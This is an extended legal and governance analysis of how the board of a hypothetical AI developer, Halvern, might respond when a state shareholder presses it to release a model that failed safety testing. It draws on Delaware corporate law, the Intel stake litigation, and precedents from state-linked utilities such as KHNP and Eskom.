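A state may also want to choose the users. In June OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the broad release followed on July 9. A government that owned shares could use such a list to favour its own suppliers or other companies it partly owns. Halvern can let the ministry suggest names, but the board should write the criteria for choosing users.

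### Access for the state alone

Giving the model only to the army is a possible compromise. It would give the state its military advantage and prevent ordinary criminals from opening an account, but the model could still hurt a hospital in some other way.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One exploited a flaw in Windows, and the next month attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft.

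An army with Halvern's model could build up a similar stock of unreported flaws much faster. It might also attack another country, which could retaliate against Halvern or its customers. Halvern can ban a member of the public who misuses the model, but it may never see what the army does on a secret network. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. It was unclear how the agency was using the model, though other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for weaknesses.

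State access can still be better than a public launch. A few hundred trained users are a smaller danger than anyone with a credit card, and some of the military need may be real. The directors should insist on terms such as these:

- Halvern runs the model on its own servers, or on an isolated network that it can inspect.
- Only named officials use it, and contractors need Halvern's permission.
- The army reports flaws in civilian software to whoever can fix them, within a fixed number of days.
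- Access ends on a set date unless the board renews it.
- The state pays what another customer would pay.

The price matters because the company is dealing directly with its largest shareholder. If the state controls Halvern, the directors would also want a committee's approval. Under California's SB 53, giving an outsider a model to use generally counts as deploying it, so even limited access may bring forward the law's publication duties.

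### A delay that ends

A delay is easiest to defend when everyone knows in advance what will end it. Halvern's board could give outside testers two weeks and 600 new attempts, including the trick that worked before, and agree to release the model if none succeeds. With no successes, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.5% by the rule of three, and a criminal with 50 tries would then have at most about a 22% chance of success, down from 64%.

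The board should write down the pass mark, the testers' names and the date it will meet again. The ministry then can't call for the test to stop halfway, and the safety team can't add a new condition after the model passes. If the fix isn't ready in two weeks, the board will have to decide again, with more information.

### What the minutes should contain

Section 142(a) of the Delaware Code requires one officer to record directors' meetings but does not specify what the record must contain. Judges give minutes a lot of weight because the company normally writes them before anyone knows how the decision turned out. In the Blue Bell case, the minutes never mentioned the positive listeria tests, which helped persuade the court that the directors had not heard about them.

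For a demand like the minister's, the minutes should cover:

- who made the demand, when, and what legal power they cited
- what the safety team found and what the directors asked about it
- which directors declared a conflict, and when they left
- who advised the board, and on what
- the options that the directors considered
- the vote, each dissenter's reasons and the majority's reasons

Suppose Halvern releases the model at once and its minutes read:

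> The board discussed the model launch. Management reported that the safeguards were performing well. After full discussion, the board approved the launch and noted the strong support of its largest shareholder.

A shareholder's lawyer could use this record against the directors. It omits the failed test and any conflicts of interest, and the only reason it gives is that the state wanted the launch. "Full discussion" could mean four minutes. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk, without having studied any documents.

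Now suppose the board waits, and the minutes read:

> On March 3 the defence minister telephoned the chair and asked the company to release the model by March 12. The minister cited no legal power and has not answered the chair's letter asking for one. Ms Orr declared that she works for the ministry, presented its case and left at 10:40. The head of safety reported that testers defeated the safeguards in 12 of 600 attempts, and took questions for 50 minutes. Outside lawyers advised on the company's safety framework. The directors considered immediate release, access for vetted banks, and delays of two and eight weeks. They voted six to two to wait two weeks for an outside test, because an attack using the model would probably cost the company more in lost customers than the wait would cost in profit. Mr Haig dissented because he expected a competitor to win the company's largest contract,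 and Ms Tandy because she wanted the full eight weeks.

A judge could disagree with this decision and still conclude that the directors were informed and acted for the company's benefit. The record would help them just as much if they had weighed the same evidence and lawfully released the model.

The secretary should keep the content of the lawyers' advice in a separate confidential note, and the method for defeating the safeguards in another. Directors should read the draft within days, while they can still correct it. They should assume that a court may see their text messages, especially if the formal record is thin. The record should not exaggerate the directors' doubts or how much they debated, because a false account could do more harm than a short one.

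A chair in a hurry may circulate a resolution by email instead of calling a meeting. Under section 141(f), this requires every director's consent, so any director can force a meeting by withholding it, unless a committee already has the power to decide.

### What the state can do next

The state can try to replace the directors. Under section 141(k), removing them takes a majority of all shares entitled to vote, so a state with 40% needs just over another 10%, or about a sixth of the remaining shares. An annual election is easier to win. If the candidates with the most votes take the seats, the state's candidates would lose only if holders of more than two-thirds of the other shares voted for their opponents.

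The state may not be able to remove the board within eight weeks. In Delaware, only the board, or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws, can call a special shareholders' meeting. Shareholders can also act in writing without a meeting, but many listed companies' charters forbid this. If the charter doesn't forbid it, a state with 51% could remove an unstaggered board in a day.

A staggered board protects Halvern less than it would protect a company with no state nominees, because the state could gain a majority by winning only two more seats at one annual meeting.

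The directors can campaign for their seats and tell shareholders why they waited, but they can't rig the election. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), a board added two seats to stop a shareholder from electing a majority. The Court of Chancery struck this down even though it thought the directors had acted in good faith.

A government may find the chief executive an easier target. In August 2025, two weeks before the US government agreed to take its stake in Intel, President Trump publicly called on the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but Tan stayed. In Canada, Ontario's new premier, Doug Ford, had promised voters to remove the head of Hydro One, an electricity company about 47% owned by the province. In July 2018 the chief executive retired and the whole board agreed to resign. That December, regulators in Washington State blocked Hydro One's purchase of a US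 utility, citing the province's interference, and Hydro One paid a $103 million termination fee.

Halvern's board should keep an up-to-date succession plan and resolve that only the board can release a model that has failed a safety test. A new chief executive then couldn't release the model on their first day. A later board majority could repeal the resolution, but it would have to do so openly.

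The loss from cancelled contracts can far exceed the contracts' value. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, but the company expected the government's measures to cost it several billion dollars in revenue. Halvern should therefore count the customers who might leave because they sell to the government, and keep enough cash to last until a court can hear the case.

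### Indemnity and insurance

Directors who fear for their own savings are easier to pressure. Under section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute, a company may pay directors' legal costs and, in suits by outsiders, damages and settlements as well. The directors must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, the company can ordinarily pay only the legal costs, because any damages go to the company and it would otherwise be paying itself.

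Insurance can fill that gap, as it did when Boeing's insurers paid for its directors' settlement. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud or knowing illegality, but often only after a court has finally decided that it happened. Halvern's directors should have a broker check for three other problems before they answer the minister:

- Some policies exclude claims by a large shareholder, which could include the state.
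- Many stop covering new decisions after a change of control.
- Most cover only claims that someone makes during the policy period, so a director who leaves needs the cover to continue, commonly for six years.

Each director should also have a signed indemnity agreement that requires the company to advance legal costs as they arise. Without a binding right, a new board chosen by the state could refuse to pay. Section 145(f) generally bars the company from withdrawing rights in the charter or bylaws after the conduct in question, unless the provision already allowed it.

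### Telling investors

US law does not require a listed company to announce every important fact immediately, but its statements must not mislead. If Halvern has told investors to expect the model this month, it should correct that forecast promptly. The full eight-week delay would cost about 3% of the company's value, which many investors would want to know before trading.

The company can announce that it is extending safety tests without describing the flaw, but it should not falsely blame a chip shortage. It should also review its standard risk warnings, because saying that the government "could" press for early releases may mislead investors if the minister has already done so.

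The ministry must not hear the news before other investors and trade on it. US rules generally bar a listed company from privately giving important information to a shareholder who is likely to trade, unless that shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. Directors should not trade until the news is public either.

### Staying to dissent or resigning in public

A director who loses the vote can stay, record a dissent and keep pressing for monitoring, a spending limit on new accounts or a plan to withdraw the model. Section 141(b) also lets a director resign at any time by written notice, but resignations can give the state control of the board. If two of the six Halvern directors not nominated by the state resign, the state's nominees need only one more vote to pass a resolution. If four resign, the nominees are a majority of the five who remain.

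Resigning doesn't always end a director's responsibility. The chairman of Puda Coal had secretly transferred its main business to himself, and its independent directors resigned after they found out. In 2013 Strine refused to dismiss the claims against them, warning that resigning is itself a breach of duty in some circumstances.

A director should usually stay while they can still win a vote or reduce harm. Resigning makes more sense once the board has chosen to break the law and the director can't stop it, or when staying would mean approving statements they know are false.

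When a director of a listed US company resigns because of a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must report the circumstances within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about them. The director can write that the board released a model after a failed safety test and against the safety team's advice, but should leave out the lawyers' advice and the method for defeating the safeguards. The director should get personal legal advice before sending the letter, because SB 53's whistleblower protection covers certain employees and may not cover someone who only sits on the board.

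## What minority shareholders can claim, and against whom

Suppose Halvern releases the model on the date the minister demanded, criminals use it to rob a bank in the third week, and the company loses $300 million as customers leave. The investors who hold the other 60% of the shares bear $180 million of that loss, and some of them will want to sue. They need evidence of how the board decided, a way around the rule that the board controls the company's lawsuits, and a defendant whom a court can order to pay. If the US government was the shareholder that demanded the release, such a defendant is the hardest of the three to find.

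### Getting the records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. A shareholder with that purpose needs a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which is more than curiosity but much less than proof. The launch and the robbery probably wouldn't be enough by themselves, but a news report that the minister had telephoned the chair a week before the launch might be.

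In March 2025 the legislature narrowed this right in the same act that rewrote section 144. Shareholders can now normally see only formal records, such as board minutes, the papers directors received and the questionnaires they filled in about their independence. A court can order more if the company kept no minutes, or if the shareholder proves a compelling need.

Inspecting a company's records also takes time. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who objected to the US government's stake in the company, asked for its records on November 20, 2025. Paisner (2026) writes in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that Intel refused on December 15 but gave him some minutes and questionnaires on December 23. According to The D&O Diary, Intel said it refused because he had shown no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. He sued on March 5, 2026, 15 weeks after his request. At the same pace,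 a Halvern investor who asked on the day of the minister's call would have some minutes within five weeks, but would not sue until seven weeks after the safety team's eight weeks had run out.

### The demand requirement

A rushed release harms Halvern directly and its shareholders only through the value of their shares. The claim therefore belongs to the company, and a shareholder can bring it only as a derivative suit. The shareholder must have owned shares when the board made the decision and must keep them during the case.

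Directors decide whether a company sues. A shareholder must therefore either ask the board to bring the case (known as making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. Asking is usually a mistake because it concedes that the board is fit to decide, and a court will then normally respect a refusal.

In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court set a single test for futility. A judge considers each director in office when the suit begins, and asks whether that director:

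- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it
- lacks independence from someone who did or does

The shareholder can go ahead if at least half the directors fail on any of these points. At Halvern that means five of nine. If the three state nominees took instructions from the ministry, the shareholder needs two more. These might be the chief executive, whose job depends on the state's votes, and a director whose consulting firm relies on government contracts.

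The state also needs two more votes to pass a resolution. If it gets them from those two directors and wins five to four, the shareholder must challenge the same five directors who approved the release. A suit is therefore most likely to survive when the state barely won. If all six other directors were independent and voted for the release, the suit would probably end before anyone had to testify.

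The charter clause on carelessness helps directors here too. A director it protects from damages does not face a substantial likelihood of liability for careless work, so the shareholder needs specific facts that point to disloyalty or bad faith.

### What a court could order

An injunction is useful only before the launch, or while Halvern can still withdraw the model. The shareholder would have to show that the claim has a reasonable chance of winning, that money can't repair the harm, and that stopping the release would not do more harm than allowing it. A judge would probably be reluctant to set an AI developer's release schedule, but an order for a ten-day delay while an independent committee voted would be easier to get.

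Damages go to the company, so the state shares in them. If Halvern's directors or their insurers paid the full $300 million, the state would recover $120 million in value through its 40% holding, even though it had asked for the release. If the state had to pay the $300 million, it would recover the same $120 million. Its net cost would be $180 million, which is what the other shareholders lost.

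### Suing a government

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue a state without its consent. In their 2010 article on government control, Kahan and Rock explained how this affects minority shareholders when the US government is the controlling shareholder. The government can move any claim against it from a Delaware court to a federal one, where the claim must fit one of three statutes in which Congress gave limited consent to be sued.

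The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for wrongs, such as negligence, for which a private person would be liable. It is unclear whether a controlling shareholder's disloyalty is that kind of wrong. The act also excludes claims based on "discretionary functions", meaning policy choices, even if the official abused that discretion. Pressing a developer to release a model so that the country stays ahead of a rival looks very much like a policy choice.

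The Tucker Act covers claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute or a contract with the government. It creates no rights itself, so the shareholder needs a right from one of those sources. This gives Halvern another reason to get the state's promises in writing. If the government agreed by contract to leave release dates to the board and then broke the agreement, Halvern would at least have a type of claim that the act covers.

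Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside unlawful action by a federal agency but can't award damages. The government may also argue that Congress left the matter to the agency's discretion. Setting aside the minister's demand would achieve nothing once the model has been released.

Most derivative suits depend on lawyers who work for a contingent fee, which they earn only by winning. Kahan and Rock thought that even a clear case of disloyalty would be too uncertain for a rational lawyer to take on those terms.

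A foreign government would have less protection. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, people can sue a foreign state in American courts over its commercial activity in the United States. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an act is commercial depends on the type of act, whatever the government's motive. Private investors vote shares and pressure boards all the time, so a Gulf state that used a controlling stake in Halvern for its own foreign policy would probably have to defend itself in court. If it had threatened to revoke an operating licence instead, it would have a much better claim to immunity. Even if the shareholders won damages, they might struggle to collect them.

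### The directors as the easier target

Immunity doesn't extend to Halvern's independent directors. Kahan and Rock imagined a lender controlled by the US Treasury. The Treasury also controls a carmaker, and it wants the lender to make cheap loans to the carmaker's customers. The Treasury chose two of the lender's seven directors. Those two explain what the Treasury wants, and all seven vote for the loans.

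Kahan and Rock saw little wrong with nominees truthfully reporting the Treasury's views, since a board should know those views. The two nominees' votes also would not have changed the result. That second defence would fail at Halvern if the release passed by five votes to four.

The other five directors have no financial interest in the loans, but they could still be liable if they knew the loans were bad for the company and approved them only because of the pressure. They would argue that the company benefits from staying on good terms with a shareholder that regulates it and could harm it much more than the loans would.

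No Delaware court has clearly decided whether that answer is good enough. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), a controlling shareholder told a committee that it would make a lower, hostile bid if the committee rejected its offer. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the committee's approval did not shift the burden of proof, because the committee could not bargain freely. The court did not have to decide whether the committee's members had acted in bad faith. A threat can therefore keep an approval from shifting the burden even if the members who gave it were loyal.

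A chief executive who speeds up a release after a phone call, without asking the board, is in a weaker position, because the state may be able to dismiss them and they will have trouble proving that the decision had nothing to do with keeping their job. Kahan and Rock noticed that the futility rules of 2010 could make such a case harder to bring, because courts trusted a board to judge a decision fairly if it had not taken part in it. That rewarded companies for keeping suspicious decisions away from their boards. The 2021 test is the same whether or not the board took part, though directors who never voted are still less likely to face liability.

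### Whether Delaware's courts should step aside

Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's judges to "duck" these cases. Delaware earns a lot of money from incorporations, and Congress could replace state company law with a federal system at any time. A Delaware judge who blocked part of a national economic policy would give Congress a reason to do so.

Under Rule 19 of the Court of Chancery, a judge may dismiss a case if an essential party is missing and can't be brought in. The government is arguably essential, because it made the demand and the directors will blame it. But if a minority shareholder names the government as a defendant, the government will move the case to federal court. The judge could therefore dismiss the suit without deciding anything about directors' duties. The Court of Chancery showed similar restraint over the 2008 emergency sale of the bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan, which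 federal officials had pressed for. It paused a challenge to the deal and let a parallel case in New York go first.

They conceded that Rule 19 fits imperfectly, because a judge could decide whether the directors were disloyal, and order them to pay, without the government being a party. The shareholders might also have no other court that could hear the whole case. If their claim against the government fell under the Tucker Act, it would go to the Court of Federal Claims, which might lack jurisdiction over the directors.

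That second concession seems more damaging than Kahan and Rock allowed. If the federal claim then failed, as they expected most such claims to, the government would have used its immunity to protect the directors who obeyed it. Investors in a Delaware company would learn that their legal protection disappears when the controlling shareholder is powerful enough, and they would pay less for shares in any company where Washington took a large stake. The proposal is legally plausible, however. In *Republic of the Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), the US Supreme Court ordered a case dismissed under the equivalent federal rule because a foreign state that was immune from suit was not a party.

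### Paisner v. Tan

Paisner's suit over the Intel stake is the nearest thing to a test of these arguments, although the government holds too few shares to control Intel. He sued all 12 directors, one of whom had joined after the deal, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department. No court has yet found any of his allegations to be true. He makes four claims:

- The directors breached their duties by approving the deal without properly investigating whether it was lawful or what else they could do.
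- They wasted company assets by giving away shares for grants that Intel had already earned or had a right to receive.
- The agreement is void because no statute lets the government take shares in a listed company in this way.
- The directors diluted other investors' votes by having the government promise to vote as the board recommends.

Paisner wants the court to declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, and award damages. The last of his four claims is direct, on the theory that the voting promise harmed shareholders themselves and not the company.

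The plaintiff argues that a demand on the board would be futile, mainly because the directors were afraid. He says any director who refused the deal could expect the same public attack as Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive whom President Trump had told to resign. The argument is strong for Tan, whose job was at stake, but the plaintiff needs at least six of the 12 directors, and he has to infer the others' fear from what happened to Tan.

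If courts accepted the inference, shareholders could easily sue almost any board that a president had threatened, but rejecting it might leave them with no remedy when a threat worked. Courts could sensibly take a middle course and ask what each director stood to lose, though such threats are often too vague to tell.

Paisner also alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict because it had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work a few months earlier. Whether or not the promise affected Skadden's advice, Halvern's board could avoid a similar allegation by hiring a firm that has made no such promise.

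On April 10, 36 days after Paisner filed the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the Commerce Department moved it to the federal court in Wilmington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Kahan and Rock had predicted that the government would do this. Paisner could have tried to stay in the Court of Chancery by suing only the directors, but canceling the Commerce Department's shares would then have been difficult. On May 21, Intel and its directors asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss the case, and the government filed its own motion, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

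Documents from the case became public in November. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of Intel's notes of an August 2025 call. According to the notes, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could say no but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the terms as proposed as not "attractive to the company", but the directors approved a deal two days later.

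Both sides can use these records. Paisner can point to a threat and to a board that accepted terms it disliked. The directors can reply that they knew what they were being asked to give up and what might happen if they refused. Intel's lawyers also argue that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

Whether the government may hold the shares at all is a separate dispute. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) argued that Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to buy shares, and that the chip statute was meant for grants and loans. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, supports government stakes in principle but welcomed the lawsuit. The Justice Department argues that the chip statute expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake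 wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

Intel's loss, if it had one, depends on how firmly it was entitled to the grants. The shares the government received were worth about $10.7 billion at the closing price on the day of the deal. If Intel could have forced the government to pay all $8.9 billion without the deal, it gave the shares away and lost the full $10.7 billion. If it had no such right, it sold them at a discount and lost about $1.9 billion. The loss may fall between these figures, because Intel still had to reach construction milestones to earn much of the money, and the deal released it from many of those obligations.

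Cancelling the shares would be worth far more than either sum. TechSpot put their value at close to $25 billion in late November, though a court might make Intel give something back.

The next hearing is on December 10, Stan reported. No ruling on the motions to dismiss had appeared by early December.

### Four earlier disputes

In each of these cases, a state used its shareholding or legal powers to make a company serve public policy, and other shareholders objected.

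| Company | What the state did | Loss claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, a US insurer | Took almost 80% of the company in 2008 in return for an $85 billion emergency loan | $25 billion at first | The state won |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, US mortgage companies | Took nearly all their profits from 2013 | $1.6 billion | Shareholders won $612.4 million in 2023, before interest |
| Eletrobras, a Brazilian power company | Voted in 2012 to renew its concessions at much lower prices | The regulator did not rule on damages; the company lost R$6.9 billion that year | The regulator fined the government R$500,000 in 2015 |
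| EDF, a French power company | Ordered it in 2022 to sell more nuclear power cheaply to rivals | €8.34 billion | France's highest administrative court upheld the order in 2023 |

The AIG case shows how much a shareholder's claims on a company's behalf can depend on the company's own board. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued the government partly for itself and other shareholders and partly on AIG's behalf. In January 2013 AIG's directors considered joining the suit and decided not to, amid public anger that a rescued company might sue its rescuers. In April AIG asked the court to end the claims Starr had brought on its behalf (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2013), and the court agreed.

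After a trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares. He awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding that the demand was illegal, because it held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue.

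Starr had also sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for breaching its duties as AIG's controlling shareholder. A federal appeals court rejected that suit in 2014, holding that federal law displaced Delaware's fiduciary duties in the rescue. A state demanding a model from Halvern could not rely so easily on these rulings, because Halvern is neither bankrupt nor being rescued.

The investors in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did better because they relied on a contract. A federal agency had run both companies since 2008. In 2012 it agreed to pay the Treasury nearly everything the companies earned instead of a 10% dividend. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency had not exceeded its statutory powers. But a jury accepted the investors' argument that the agency had broken a promise of fair dealing implied in the terms of their shares.

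Sovereign immunity did not bar the shareholders' suit, because they were suing the two companies and the agency that ran them. The Treasury had received the profits but was no longer a defendant by trial. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and the defendants appealed.

Brazil's securities regulator held that the government broke the law by voting, as Eletrobras's controlling shareholder, on the renewal of the company's concessions. Brazilian law bars shareholders from voting when their interests conflict with the company's, and the government was also the authority that granted the concessions. The regulator ruled against the government even though cheaper electricity was a legitimate policy and Brazilian law lets a state-controlled company pursue some public aims. The fine was worth about $160,000, less than 0.01% of the company's loss that year, and none of it went to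 the other shareholders.

Halvern's directors could do what EDF's did if the state ever issued a binding order. The French state owned about 84% of EDF when it told the company to sell extra power to competitors for €46.20 per megawatt-hour. EDF had already sold much of its output, so it had to buy power back at several times that price. It obeyed the order, objected and claimed compensation from the state.

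The court upheld the order because the ministers had acted within their powers under French energy law. That ruling badly weakened EDF's separate claim for €8.34 billion in compensation. Even if EDF had won the full amount, the minority's share would have been worth only about €1.3 billion, because the state owned 84% of the company. By June 2023 the state had bought out the other shareholders at €12 a share, so no minority shareholders remained to benefit from any compensation.

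### A director who yields

The AIG and EDF cases suggest that a minority shareholder will seldom recover much from the state, so a lawyer will consider claims against the directors who gave in to it. Halvern's directors have a reasonable defence if they gave in to protect the company and can show how they concluded that doing so would protect it.

Suppose the directors expect to recover half the profit lost through delay, so that waiting eight weeks is worth $90 million to shareholders. Officials then threaten to cancel contracts worth $400 million in profit. If the board thinks there is a one in four chance they will, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million, and an early release becomes slightly better for the company. Directors who released a lawful model for that reason would have a good argument that they had acted in good faith.

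A shareholder would reply that the board should have considered the chance of defeating the threat in court, as Anthropic partly did, and the harm from the next demand by officials who had learned that threats work. A board should weigh both. The D&O Diary expects future cases to involve much the same dispute, with shareholders saying that directors bought favour from a regulator and directors saying that the company needed the regulator's cooperation.

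The defence doesn't cover a director who was protecting a personal position, so any director whom an official has threatened personally should leave the decision to the others. The board should also refuse favours that look personal. At Intel, the government's promise to vote with the board keeps officials from using their shares to interfere, but it also helps the directors keep their seats. Halvern could get most of the protection without the conflict if the state agreed to vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, or took non-voting shares.

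Directors who yield can also preserve the company's claim against the state, for example by writing to the ministry that Halvern is acting under protest and is not giving up any right to compensation. The letter may never lead to compensation, but it would make it harder for the state to argue later that Halvern had agreed freely.

### A director who refuses

A board that waits could face a suit for the $320 million of profit that the delay might cost, but the suit would be weak. The directors gained nothing personally from refusing, so a shareholder would have trouble showing that a demand that the board sue would be futile. If the case went ahead, the business judgment rule would protect an informed decision, and the usual charter clause would protect the directors from damages for a careless one.

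In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team incorporated in Delaware, sued because the team would not install lights and play night games at home. Every other major league team played night games at home, and the Cubs were losing money. According to the complaint, the team's president and majority owner, Philip Wrigley, thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case. It found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and thought the neighbourhood's condition might well matter to the team in the long run. Halvern's directors would have much more evidence to support their decision than Wrigley had, because they would have a failed safety test and a written opinion from their safety team.

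A refusal would be harder to defend if a director owned shares in a competitor, because the director might be accused of delaying Halvern's model to help that competitor. It would also be harder to defend if the directors of an ordinary company recorded that they were protecting the public at their shareholders' permanent expense.

The state has another way to bring the claim. If it wins a majority of the board at the next election, the new directors can have Halvern itself sue the old ones, and no demand rule would apply. The business judgment rule and the charter clause still would, so the old directors would probably win, but they could spend a year or two defending the suit.

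## How caution was overridden or upheld at state-linked utilities

No Delaware court has yet judged a board that released an AI model because a state shareholder wanted it. Electricity companies have faced a similar choice for decades, because governments want uninterrupted power and engineers sometimes want to shut a plant down. In South Korea and South Africa, power stations kept running with untrustworthy parts or overdue repairs. In France, the utility shut reactors during an energy crisis. The state held a majority stake in all three countries, which gave it more power than Halvern's 40% shareholder has.

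### Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power

Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP) ran all 23 of South Korea's reactors in 2012. It was a wholly owned subsidiary of Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), a company listed in Seoul and New York and majority-owned by the government. Since 2011 the country's president had appointed KHNP's chief executive, who signed a performance contract with the energy minister. KEPCO's private investors shared KHNP's losses but had little say over who ran it.

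The South Korean government wanted cheap electricity and an export industry. Reactors supplied about a third of the country's power, and KHNP generally ran them at full capacity except when it refuelled or serviced them. In 2009 a group led by KEPCO won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The Los Angeles Times' *Scandal threatens South Korea nuclear-export ambitions* (2012) reported plans for 18 more plants at home before 2030. The Diplomat (2013) pointed out that, until 2011, the agencies that oversaw nuclear safety were also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

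In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 parts delivered over nearly ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. The parts, which included fuses and switches, were not critical to safety. KHNP shut the two most affected reactors and restarted both by January.

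The much more serious forgery that came to light in May 2013 involved control cables that help cool the fuel and contain radioactive material in an accident. The cables had to keep working in the heat and pressure of a major leak. A Korean testing firm sent part of the work to a Canadian laboratory, which reported that some of the cable had failed. An employee of the Korean firm then altered the result, according to *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (Ozharovsky, 2013). The regulator later said the cables had failed nine of 12 tests.

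Someone at the state-financed company that designed the plants should have caught this, but prosecutors charged some of its officials with taking bribes from the testing firm to accept the parts, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). KHNP normally received test results from its suppliers, not directly from the laboratories. The Canadian finding therefore had to pass through people who would lose money, or a bribe, if it reached KHNP unchanged.

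It is hard to say what KHNP's board did about the engineers' warning, because the forgers had removed it. The reported charges concern forgery and bribery, not any order by a minister or decision by the board to install cable that had failed.

An anonymous tip led to the discovery of the faulty cables. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, a South Korean regulator set up in 2011, ordered two reactors to shut down and kept a third from restarting and a fourth from opening. Park (2013) reported in *S. Korea halts two more reactors over faulty parts* that 10 of the country's 23 reactors were then offline for various reasons, and that the government warned of "unprecedented" power shortages. The energy ministry expected summer demand of 79,000 megawatts and supply of 77,000. Each reactor produced about 1,000 megawatts, so the three existing ones could have closed the gap. The regulator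 kept them off until January 2014, after KHNP had replaced the cables.

Investigators found 277 forged documents among 22,000 from 20 reactors, and another 2,010 among 218,000 from eight more units, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Prosecutors indicted 100 people. Kim's *From Nuclear Powerhouse to Nuclear Mafia* reports that courts sentenced 68 of them to a total of 253 years in prison. Those sentenced included Kim Jong-shin, a former KHNP president who had bribed an aide to South Korea's president for favourable treatment. The government also dismissed KHNP's serving chief executive for failing to supervise the company.

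KHNP sued the cable company and others for about 400 billion won, mostly for delays to two reactors under construction, and was awarded 13.5 billion. Baek explains in *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts* that the courts rejected the claim for delay because KHNP had found defects in other parts too. They accepted losses of about 100 billion won, but the contract capped the supplier's liability at the total contract price, even for deliberate wrongdoing. If Halvern pays an outside firm to test its safeguards, a similar clause could limit its claim over a faked result to the firm's fee.

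The problem continued after the prison sentences. In October 2025, KHNP gave a member of parliament figures showing 718 counterfeit bearings at four nuclear plants, according to Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*.

### Eskom

The South African government owns all of Eskom, which generates most of the country's electricity, mainly from coal. In the 2010s the minister of public enterprises proposed its directors to the Cabinet. Eskom had no minority shareholders, so customers and taxpayers bore the cost of its mistakes.

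Successive governments wanted to avoid load shedding, the planned power cuts that Eskom rotates between areas when it can't meet demand. A government paper warned in 1998 that the country would run short of capacity by about 2007, but the government kept Eskom from building new stations until 2004 because it hoped private companies would build them. The cuts began at about the time the paper had predicted, and President Thabo Mbeki admitted in 2007 that Eskom had been right and the government wrong.

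Eskom's engineers aimed to have about 80% of capacity available, with 10% shut for planned maintenance and 10% allowed for breakdowns. But Eskom had too few stations, so shutting a unit for maintenance could mean cutting customers' power that day, while postponing the work only made a later breakdown more likely. Eskom repeatedly postponed it, including around the 2010 football World Cup.

The availability of Eskom's generating fleet fell from about 85% in the year to March 2010 to about 75% four years later, according to its annual figures. On a fleet of roughly 42,000 megawatts, that drop was equal to 4,200 megawatts, about the output of one of its largest coal stations. In January 2015 the chief executive, Tshediso Matona, said that Eskom could no longer put off maintenance to keep the lights on, and that South Africans should expect more power cuts.

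Two months later the board suspended him along with the finance director and two other senior executives. The official reason was an inquiry into the company's poor performance. The directors had hesitated at a meeting two days earlier and agreed only after the minister, Lynne Brown, met them.

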